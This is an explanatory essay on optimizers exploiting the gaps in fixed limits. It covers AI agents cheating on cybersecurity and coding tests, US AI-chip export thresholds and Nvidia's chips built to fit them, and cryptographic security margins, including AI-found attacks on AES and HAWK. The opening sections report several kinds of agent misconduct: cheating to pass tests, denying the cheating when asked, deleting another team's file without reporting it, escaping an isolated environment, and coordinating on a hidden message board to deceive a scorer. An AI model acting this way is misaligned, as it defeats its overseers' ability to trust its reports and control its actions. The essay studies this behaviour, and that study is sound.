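Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested general instructions against cheating, using 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without such instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. One way they cheated was by finding a published solution online. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent.

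Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. This shift resembles the one Yudkowsky predicted, in which an optimizer moves to the nearest unblocked strategy. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each model tried each task only once per prompt, so some of those increases may be chance.

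Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five leading models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to cheating when asked.

### The gap between models in December 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests, in December 2026. It includes cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports.

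| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than Thaman's and includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

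The estimates are also rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order near the top of the table is uncertain. But sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

That gap is evidence that some capable models don't cheat often even when they can. Models from the same developer differ widely, with Google's ranging from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Skill at the task doesn't explain the difference either. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but o3 cheated in 11.8 percent of standard runs and Opus 4.5 in none. How developers train each model seems to matter a great deal.

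A low rate is harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained away the tendency to look for shortcuts, or only the particular shortcuts that tests usually contain. A model may also behave well for the wrong reason. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a grid puzzle with a hidden score that measures whether an agent avoids resisting shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect and walked into it.

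### Does safety have to hold in the worst case?

These results are relevant to an older dispute about whether a safe AI system has to be adversarially robust, meaning that it stays safe even under the worst inputs or plans a search could find.

In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), Scott Garrabrant argued that strong optimization makes small differences matter. Suppose one plan in a billion has a flaw that gives it an undeserved high score. As with adversarial examples, the flaw hardly matters if a plan is picked at random, but it decides the outcome if an optimizer compares all the plans and picks the highest score, even if the optimizer isn't hostile.

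Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson from computer security. A cautious programmer puts extra locks on the file that stores users' passwords, while one with what he calls a security mindset stores only a scrambled form of each password. The scrambled form is enough to check a login but very hard to turn back into the password, so a thief who steals the file gains much less. The equivalent for AI is a design whose safety rests on a few well-understood assumptions instead of a growing list of patches.

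Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied in 2022 that the need for a flawless grader comes from designs in which one part of the system grades plans and another searches for the plan with the highest grade. In those designs, the grader does have to be right about every plan the search can reach. Turner's advice was the title of the essay, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*.

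He compares a child who has come to value working hard with one who values a high rating from his mother. The second child has a reason to look for plans that would fool his mother, because he would gain from them. The first child has no such reason, because fooling her wouldn't get any more work done. Similarly, a coding agent that aimed at working software could have a somewhat mistaken idea of good software and still have no reason to look for that idea's weak points.

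Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 response to an interview with Yudkowsky that computer security is a poor comparison for AI, because security engineers face attackers whatever they build, whereas an AI system becomes an attacker only if its training has already gone wrong. One could add that people also fail a standard of holding up in the worst case. A skilled con artist can fool almost anyone, yet most people don't go looking for ways to fool themselves.

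The best answer to Turner and Pope is that training is itself a search. Nobody can write an aim directly into a neural network. Instead, a training algorithm reinforces runs that pass the test, including any that passed by cheating, which makes whatever produced those runs more likely. This account predicts the higher cheating rates seen after reinforcement learning.

It may also be hard to stop agents from searching for loopholes without losing something useful. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases in which learning systems surprised their developers. Some are exploits, while others are discoveries, such as a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that broke the conventions of expert play and helped win the game. They argue that the same optimization process produces both.

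Turner also replies that reward reinforces only what an agent actually did in training, so an exploit it never tried was never reinforced, however high it would have scored. Çağatan and Zhao saw something similar when they trained small language models on the visible score in grid puzzles. The models settled early on a strategy that earned some reward and never discovered safer ones. This supports Turner's account of how training works, but the gap between the visible and hidden scores still widened, so training can settle on a bad strategy even when it doesn't search every option.

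Yudkowsky has also written that if an AI system is searching for ways around its safety measures, its designers have already made a mistake. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether developers can reliably train a system that doesn't search, and how much protection they need if they aren't sure they have succeeded.

The cheating rates support one of Turner and Pope's claims, that a capable agent trained with rewards doesn't have to cheat often. But developers can't yet assume that an agent won't search for weaknesses. Two models that never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated on 1 to 2 percent of the hard ones, and most of Gui's models kept looking for an answer that wasn't there. For now, it seems sensible both to train agents that don't look for weaknesses and to build tests that withstand agents that do.

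### A low rate over a million runs

At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that runs a million times cheats about 8,000 times. A measured rate of zero from a small sample is not much more reassuring. The two Claude models that never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks had roughly 275 scored runs each. Zero cheating in that many runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3 percent, or 13,000 cheats in a million runs.

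Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes far more testing. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no cheating in n runs would be about e^(−n/1,000,000), which falls to 5 percent at about 3 million runs. Thaman's runs cost $5 to $50 each, so 3 million of them would cost $15 million to $150 million. The test would also have to use tasks like those in deployment, because the rate depends so much on task difficulty.

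Many of these cheats would do little damage. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving in real use, under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, it rated 79 percent of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many runs produced them, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to benchmarks.

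A low rate of cheating can also be misleading when developers rerun an agent until it passes. Suppose an agent solves a hard task honestly in 1 run out of 1,000 and passes by cheating in 8. A developer who reruns it until a submission passes will accept a cheat eight times out of nine. The agent may not be looking for weaknesses in the test, but the developer is in effect searching for them by discarding every run that fails. This is a practical case of Garrabrant's point, and it applies to any system that keeps only the outputs that pass a test. The problem is smaller when honest solutions are common. If the agent solved the task honestly half the time and cheated at the same rate, fewer than 2 percent of the accepted submissions would be cheats.

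Multiplying a rate by a number of runs also assumes that each run is like the ones in the test. That assumption fails if agents share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent still did if an AI reviewer had rejected it.

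Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with no shared record, at a rate of 70 percent compared with 32 percent for agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. One agent that discovers a cheat can therefore make many others more likely to cheat, so a team that shares its work probably needs to delete cheats from the shared record as well as reject them.

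Keeping agents apart would help if the separation held. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone would be a poor guide to how such a group will behave.

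## US export thresholds for AI chips

A firm can search a boundary as hard as any agent does without breaking any rules. When a government publishes the performance level above which a product needs a licence, every designer knows how good a product it can sell without one. US limits on exporting AI chips to China are a well-documented example, because there are published numbers for both the limits and the chips that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, made to fit them.

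The US government wants to keep China from training AI systems that would help it build weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. The export rules set the boundary using scores for a single chip, which are only a proxy for the danger of what a buyer could do with thousands of them. Since customers pay for performance, the best lawful chip is likely to sit close to the limit, as the best policy does in constrained training.

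### The two limits of October 2022

The first rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. From October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it reached both of these limits:

- **Processing:** a score of 4,800 or more, which is the number of operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each value the chip works on.
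- **Link speed:** the ability to exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, counting both directions.

Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds at different levels of precision comparable. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values and 624 trillion on 8-bit values, and multiplying each figure in trillions by its number of bits gives 4,992. Link speed matters because developers train large models across many chips that constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting for data.

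A chip that fell short of either limit was exempt, so Nvidia had to lower only one of the two numbers. The A100 had a link speed of exactly 600. Its successor, the H100, had a link speed of 900 and a processing score of 15,832, so getting under the processing limit would have required cutting its computing speed by 70 percent. Nvidia instead used the nearest unblocked strategy, which was legal. It cut the link speed of both chips to 400, left their speed on AI work unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

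A slower link delays training more when the chips spend more of their time exchanging data. If transfers take up 10 percent of a training run on H100s and the chips sit idle during them, the same run takes 12.5 percent longer on H800s, where transfers take 2.25 times as long. Engineers can often reduce that delay by letting the chips compute while data is moving. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and arranged the work so that less data had to cross the slow links.

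The US Bureau of Industry and Security similarly concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### Replacing link speed with density

That document revised the limits in October 2023 and dropped the link-speed test. (In one reply to commenters, the Bureau wrote that it had kept this parameter, but the new limits don't include it.) After that, whether the A800 and H800 needed a licence depended only on their processing performance, and both were over the limit of 4,800.

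Dropping the test would not have been enough for long. A buyer could still have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips, each scoring under 4,800. To prevent this, the Bureau added a limit on performance density, which exporters calculate in three steps:

1. For each kind of value the chip can process, multiply its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits.
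2. Take the highest result. This is the chip's total processing performance, or its processing score.
3. Divide the score by the area of the processor silicon in square millimetres. The area includes memory caches built into the processor but excludes separate memory stacks. It counts only silicon made with modern transistor designs, typically the 16-nanometre generation or later.

The A100 has 826 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 4,992/826 = 6.04.

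Density separates a small modern chip from a large old one with the same score, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. CSET's analysts think officials wanted to lower the processing limit to 1,600, but that alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips. The Bureau also exempted chips scoring under 4,800 that firms neither design nor market for data centres.

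The density limit is 5.92, about 2 percent below the A100's 6.04. Officials probably set it there to catch smaller chips built with the A100's technology. Suppose a designer divides an A100 into three equal chips. Each scores 1,664, far below the 4,800 limit, but the three together match the original. Dividing the chip also divides its area, so each piece still has a density of 6.04 and needs a licence. With a density limit of 6.1, the main limits would not cover any of the three.

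A 2 percent margin is thin, though. Slowing an A100 by 4 percent lowers its score to about 4,790 and its density to 5.80, both under the main limits. The Bureau therefore needed another way to cover such chips.

### A buffer zone below the main limits

It created a second category just below the first. For data-centre chips, the limits were:

| Category | Processing score | Density | Requirement for export to China |
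|---|---|---|---|
| Main limits | 4,800 or more | any | Licence, usually refused |
| Main limits | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, usually refused |
| Buffer zone | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice 25 days before export |
| Buffer zone | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice 25 days before export |

An exporter with a chip in the buffer zone had to notify the Bureau, which then had 25 days to consult other agencies and decide whether to object. The exporter also needed a written purchase order and could not sell to military users. One notice covered repeat shipments under the same order. CSET treats the procedure as an expedited licence and notes that nobody outside the government knew what standard officials would apply.

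There is a good case for this arrangement. Some companies had complained that the 2022 rule was so complicated that firms would either break it by accident or give up lawful exports to be safe. With a published number, most firms know exactly how the rule applies to their chips, and officials need to use their judgement only on chips in the buffer zone, closest to the limit. Officials also learn about a new design before it ships.

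But the lower edge of a buffer zone is published too. For a chip the size of the A100, the zone began at a processing score of 2,400. A chip that scored higher could stay outside the zone only if its performance density was below 1.6, which required more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, almost twice the area of an A100.

### The H20 and the property it kept

Nvidia's next three chips for China were each within 4 percent of a different limit. The main one, the H20, has a processing score of 2,368, which is 1.3 percent under 2,400. It has as much silicon as an H100 but only 15 percent of the processing score, so its density is 2.9. Of the two smaller chips released with it, the L20 has a density of 3.14, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 has a processing score of 1,544, against the 1,600 at which density starts to count.

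The buffer zone still roughly halved the processing power that Nvidia could sell without a licence, because it lowered the limit that Nvidia designed to. Without the zone, a chip of the H20's size could have scored up to 4,799 and needed no licence.

The 2023 limits no longer covered link speed, and they did not cover memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. The H20 has the same link speed as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second, and reads memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350.

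Memory bandwidth matters most when a language model is writing text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters for every word or word fragment. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them at most 48 times a second and an H20 57 times. The H20 could be faster for one user at a time, even though it was meant to be the weaker chip. This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once for all of them and processing becomes the bottleneck.

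The table compares the chips with the limits, using published specifications for the data-centre versions with the fastest links. It applies both sets of limits to every chip, including those that came out later.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed, GB/s | Density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | 2,039 | Over | Over |
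| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | 2,039 | Exempt | Over |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Over | Over |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Exempt | Over |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Exempt | Exempt |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Over | Over |

### Licensing decisions in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia said in a company filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Officials had found the properties that the published limits missed. But three months later, they assured Nvidia that it could resume selling the H20, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

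In a larger reversal, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's rival MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. For chips with a processing score under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

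The H200 scores more than three times the main limit of 2023. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the MI325X at 20,800, or 1 percent below the new limit. But both chips were already on the market, so in this case officials seem to have fitted the limit to the chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That argument does not concern a loophole in the old limits.

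The January rule is harder to game than the earlier ones. It now measures memory bandwidth, and it applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States. A US laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples before each shipment leaves the country, and the exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. Shipments of a chip to China also can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers. A chip made only for China, like the H800 or the H20, would have a quota of zero, which removes most of the reason to design one.

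The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. But in July 2026 he told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China began admitting limited numbers in August under its own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

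In November, Nvidia announced that it would stop selling the H200 in China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries, and quotes a Georgetown researcher who says this was because Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. The low sales are therefore poor evidence that US limits were holding.

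### Counting chips together

A limit on each chip does not stop companies from renting computing power abroad. CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers, including American ones. Technopolis News reported that by November 2026 every leading Chinese AI model showed signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. An export lawyer quoted in the report thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China.

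The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, extends the controls to such data centres. An exporter now needs a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted from there. Most sales to US companies in those five countries are exempt.

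Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a combined processing score of 12,000,000, or about 758 H200s or 2,400 A100s. The new requirements add to the existing licence requirements for shipping chips to China. The buffer category was still on the control list in June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Exporters in December 2026 therefore have to consider both the score of each chip and the total in each data centre.

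A combined score is a better measure because it is much closer to what the government is worried about. Splitting the same computing power among more, smaller controlled chips leaves the total unchanged. The rule also adds up the scores of data centres linked to share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit by putting the chips in two connected buildings.

The rule still leaves some ways to avoid it. On the day it took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to check whether their data centres count as linked, and to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers. The rule covers only chips on the control list, so a chip with the H20's scores appears to fall outside it. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, but this exemption will work as intended only if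 someone checks what the chips are running.

### How much capability the limits removed

A limit that forces a firm to sell a worse product has arguably partly worked, just as a speed limit slows traffic even if every driver travels at exactly the limit. The fair test is how much worse the product became. The table shows this for the best Nvidia chip from this series that Chinese buyers could lawfully get in each period. Percentages are relative to the H100.

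| Period | Chip | Processing | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, until the October revision | H800 | 100% | 100% | 44% | Nvidia redesigned its chip to fit the limit |
| From the revision until April 2025 | H20 | 15% | 119% | 100% | The Bureau chose better measures, and Nvidia redesigned again |
| From January 2026, with a licence | H200 | 100% | 143% | 100% | The government relaxed its policy |

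The reply is weak for the H800. Buyers lost more than half of the link speed, but this probably had little effect on training, and the Bureau itself thought the limits had failed to keep out comparable chips.

The reply is much stronger for the H20. Nvidia again designed the chip to fall just under the limit, but buyers got 85 percent less processing power than the H100 offers. If processing power is the bottleneck, a training run that takes a month on 10,000 H100s would need about 67,000 H20s to finish in the same time, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. Buyers who mainly wanted to run finished models lost far less, and perhaps nothing. How well the 2023 limits worked therefore depends on whether the danger comes from training models or from using them.

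The H200 decision then restored everything the H20 had lost. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20, close to the ratio of 6.7 between their processing scores. The decision brought the largest increase in what Chinese buyers could lawfully obtain. Because this increase came from a change of policy, counting it as a case of chip designers getting round a fixed limit would exaggerate how easily firms can do that.

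The signs that Chinese developers trained on Blackwell chips are harder to interpret. The developers would have had little reason to use forbidden chips if the permitted ones had been good enough, which suggests that the limits hurt them. But if the reports are right, they also avoided most of that harm.

Revising a limit after each redesign has another drawback, which is that the new limit doesn't affect chips that have already shipped. The Bureau took a year to close the gap in the 2022 rule, and CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on the chips they had stockpiled. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, fourteen months after the Bureau announced the limits that ended H800 sales.

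## Key lengths and security margins in cryptography

An encrypted message, like a chip that has already shipped, can't be fixed by a later change to the rules. An eavesdropper can record the message today and decrypt it in ten years if someone has found a way by then. Cryptographers therefore assume from the start that an adversary will search for any weakness they left and knows everything about the system except the key.

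Most ciphers can be broken by search in principle, but the search would take too much computation to be practical. Cryptographers call this computational security. Some error-correcting codes also rely on the adversary having limited computing power. The written boundary is the amount of work a successful attack is supposed to take, according to the specification. The true boundary is the amount of work needed for the most efficient attack that exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

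### What one more bit costs an attacker

A key is a random string of bits, so a k-bit key has 2ᵏ possible values. The simplest attack is to try them all, and each added bit doubles the work.

An attacker who can test a trillion keys a second can try every 64-bit key in about seven months. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 10¹⁹ years, roughly 800 million times the age of the universe. With a million times as much computing power, the attacker could try every 64-bit key in 18 seconds, but the 128-bit keys would still take 10¹³ years.

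A longer key adds little work for the defender. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher, scrambles data in repeated rounds, 10 with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Moving to the longer key therefore takes 40 percent more rounds and multiplies the work of trying every key by 2¹²⁸.

The security margin from a long key depends on the attacker being unable to tell whether a guess is close. In the hypothetical system described earlier, a searcher who could tell which single changes helped needed at most 100 flips to set all 100 switches. A good cipher gives no such feedback, because a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces the same sort of gibberish as a random key.

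Cryptographers also use bits to compare systems that attackers can break faster than by trying every key. Cook (2026) explains in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that a system has x bits of security if attacking it takes as much computation as breaking AES with an x-bit key.

### Rounds to spare

Key length protects a cipher only if nobody knows a much better attack than trying every key. Designers need another margin in case someone finds such an attack, and for ciphers like AES they measure it in rounds. Cryptanalysts test attacks on versions of the cipher with fewer rounds. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2019) defines the security margin as the gap between the highest number of rounds attacked and the number in the specification. Attacks on AES with a 128-bit key have reached 7 of its 10 rounds, which leaves a margin of three.

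The table uses figures from Aumasson's slides and, for seven rounds, a 2026 result. The times assume a trillion operations a second.

| Rounds of AES | Work | Year of attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2¹⁶ | 2019 | Instant |
| 6 | 2⁴⁴ | 2000 | 18 seconds |
| 7 | 2⁸⁹ | 2026 | 20 million years |
| 10 (full cipher) | about 2¹²⁸ | Trying every key | 10¹⁹ years |

Adding the seventh round multiplies the attacker's work by 2⁴⁵. The seven-round attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choosing, which would take 1.3 trillion years at a trillion texts a second. Cryptanalysts still count it as an attack because it needs less computation than trying every key.

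Aumasson thinks that these margins are often too wide and that they vary between ciphers for no good reason. He accepts that designers should be cautious with a new cipher, but complains that they seldom remove rounds after years of attacks have made little progress. He proposed cutting SHA-3, a standard for computing short fingerprints of files, from 24 rounds to 10, which would make it 2.4 times as fast. A favourable reply, *JP* (2019), adds that fewer rounds would save power in small devices. According to bfswa's *Too Much Crypto explained*, several large software projects have since adopted BLAKE3, a faster relative of one of the functions he criticized.

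The security expert Bruce Schneier took the opposite view earlier. *Towards post quantum symmetric cryptography* quotes his rule that if you can break n rounds of a cipher, you design it with 2n or 3n. By that rule, AES with a 128-bit key should have 14 to 21 rounds, or 12 to 18 if only practical attacks count.

A later result from an AI system supports Aumasson's view. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster. This removes 8 to 10 bits of work, but the attack is still infeasible and the eighth round remains unbroken.

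LEA, a less studied cipher, did worse. It is a standard cipher for low-power devices and has 24 rounds. The best attack on a 13-round version used to need 2⁸⁶ steps and an impossible amount of data. Mythos Preview found one that takes under an hour on a desktop computer, and Anthropic is still working out how far it extends to 14 rounds. Anyone who had cut LEA to 14 rounds because the 13-round attack looked impractical would now have reason to worry.

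Aumasson seems right that a wide margin needs a reason, and that the most heavily studied ciphers may have more rounds than they need. But slow progress in attacks can reflect the limits of those searching for them as well as the strength of the cipher. Using too few rounds is also a worse mistake than using too many, because it can expose every message an eavesdropper has stored, whereas extra rounds waste some computing time.

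A cipher's reputation can discourage people and machines from testing it. Claude at first declined to look for a better attack on AES because so many people had already studied it. It found the main idea for one within about a week, after its operator repeatedly told it to look for something new.

### HAWK

A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a private key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. HAWK was a candidate for a new US signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Its designers submitted it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in June 2023. NIST started with 40 candidates and cut them to 14 in October 2024. After another 18 months of evaluation, HAWK was among the nine that remained, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

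A message in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST's view that HAWK still needed "a more complete understanding" of its "relatively novel security assumptions".

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. One of its researchers, not an expert in this kind of cryptography, had worked with Mythos Preview for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they hadn't settled whether that was possible. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme on July 29, after confirming the result.

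Halving the exponent reduces security far more than speeding up the attacker's computers does. An attack that took 2ⁿ operations now takes only the square root of that, 2^(n/2), so 128 bits of security become 64. The attacker in the earlier example would need seven months instead of 10¹⁹ years.

| What the attacker gains | 128 bits become | 256 bits become | Bits needed to get back to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
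| A million times the computing power | 108 | 236 | 148 |
| An attack that halves the exponent | 64 | 128 | 256 |

A faster computer reduces the security of every key by the same number of bits. An attack that halves the exponent removes more bits of security from longer keys, but doubling the key length restores the original strength.

For HAWK, "halved" is a slight simplification. The designers found that the attack roughly halves the block size, a number that determines most of the computation required. For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for cryptanalysts, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic's program recovers a HAWK-256 key in a few hours. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the versions meant for real use, the estimated work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far more than is feasible.

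So nobody could have forged a HAWK-512 signature, and longer keys would have repaired the damage. But the designers explain on the Hawk website that simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would make the scheme uncompetitive. Longer keys add little overhead in AES, but HAWK's main attraction was its small size. A public key and signature together take 1,579 bytes in HAWK-512 and 3,661 in HAWK-1024. The newsletter qtonicquantum points out that the larger version is about as big as ML-DSA-44, an existing standard that HAWK was supposed to improve on.

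NIST publishes candidates so that people can find flaws before anyone depends on them, and it had identified the assumptions that needed more study. It would therefore be a little unfair to the reviewers to conclude that their two years of work were worth less than 60 hours of machine time. People have also broken candidates more thoroughly without AI. An attack on SIKE, an earlier candidate for a different standard, took an hour on a laptop, and longer keys would not have made SIKE secure.

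Still, the attack needed no new mathematics. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes it as a more thorough application of well-known tools. According to qtonicquantum, a second researcher soon disclosed a different attack on HAWK, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Apparently, the flaws could be found with existing methods, but too few people had looked hard enough.

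Green expects AI to find more weaknesses in public-key systems, such as signatures, than in ciphers like AES. Designers can make a cipher as messy as they like, but a public-key system needs a tidy mathematical problem that is hard for everyone except the holder of the private key. That tidiness gives an attacker more to exploit. Cryptographers know of only a handful of suitable problems.

### Factoring records and RSA

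RSA, a public-key system from 1977, has lost strength much more predictably. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor that number can work out the private key.

The number field sieve, the best general factoring method known, is much faster than trying every possible factor. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that an 862-bit RSA key has about 74 bits of security and a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, about 107. Doubling the attacker's work therefore takes about 36 extra bits of key. That is far more than AES needs, but designers can still calculate the key length required for a given security margin.

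They check the calculation against public factoring records. Nadia Heninger, a computer scientist who has helped set some, told SciTechDaily that new records are needed regularly to update recommended key sizes.

| Year | Largest number factored, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 512 |
| 2005 | 663 |
| 2009 | 768 |
| 2019 | 795 |
| 2026 | 896 |

ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition* reports that the researchers who set the 2009 record expected 1,024-bit keys to become similarly vulnerable within a decade. That was too pessimistic, as the record had risen by about 26 bits a year in the previous decade but has risen by only about 8 a year since. The forecast erred on the safe side and gave people a reason to move to longer keys in good time.

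Two RSA factoring records fell within 16 days in September 2026, first for an 862-bit number and then for an 896-bit one, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Weis found the factors of the larger number with Claude's help and gives them in *RSA-896* (2026). Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics chips (GPUs), as Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's factoring results to faster engineering, not new mathematics, and estimates that a 2,048-bit key is 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit number. At that ratio, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years.

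The same month, researchers published a less expected result, an attack on "textbook" RSA, which lacks the padding that most systems add. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, reports that the attack brings the computation within reach of governments and might affect privacy services run by Apple and Cloudflare, though it is not very practical yet. The researchers had found a method that the usual calculation of RSA's strength left out, with no change in key length or sudden improvement in computers.

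### Searches nobody has tried

Designers can calculate the margin a key needs against more search of a known kind. If attackers' computing power doubled every year, a key 40 bits beyond their reach today would last 40 years. Designers can allow for faster chips, bigger budgets and better software in the same way.

No such calculation covers a new kind of attack. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces them partly to AI-generated papers from Google. Those papers proved how long the number field sieve takes without relying on unproven assumptions, which makes the margin against the sieve more certain but doesn't rule out a faster method. Grassi (2019) notes that nobody can usually prove the security of ciphers like AES. The best known attack gives only an upper limit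 on a system's strength, just as it does on an image classifier's robust accuracy.

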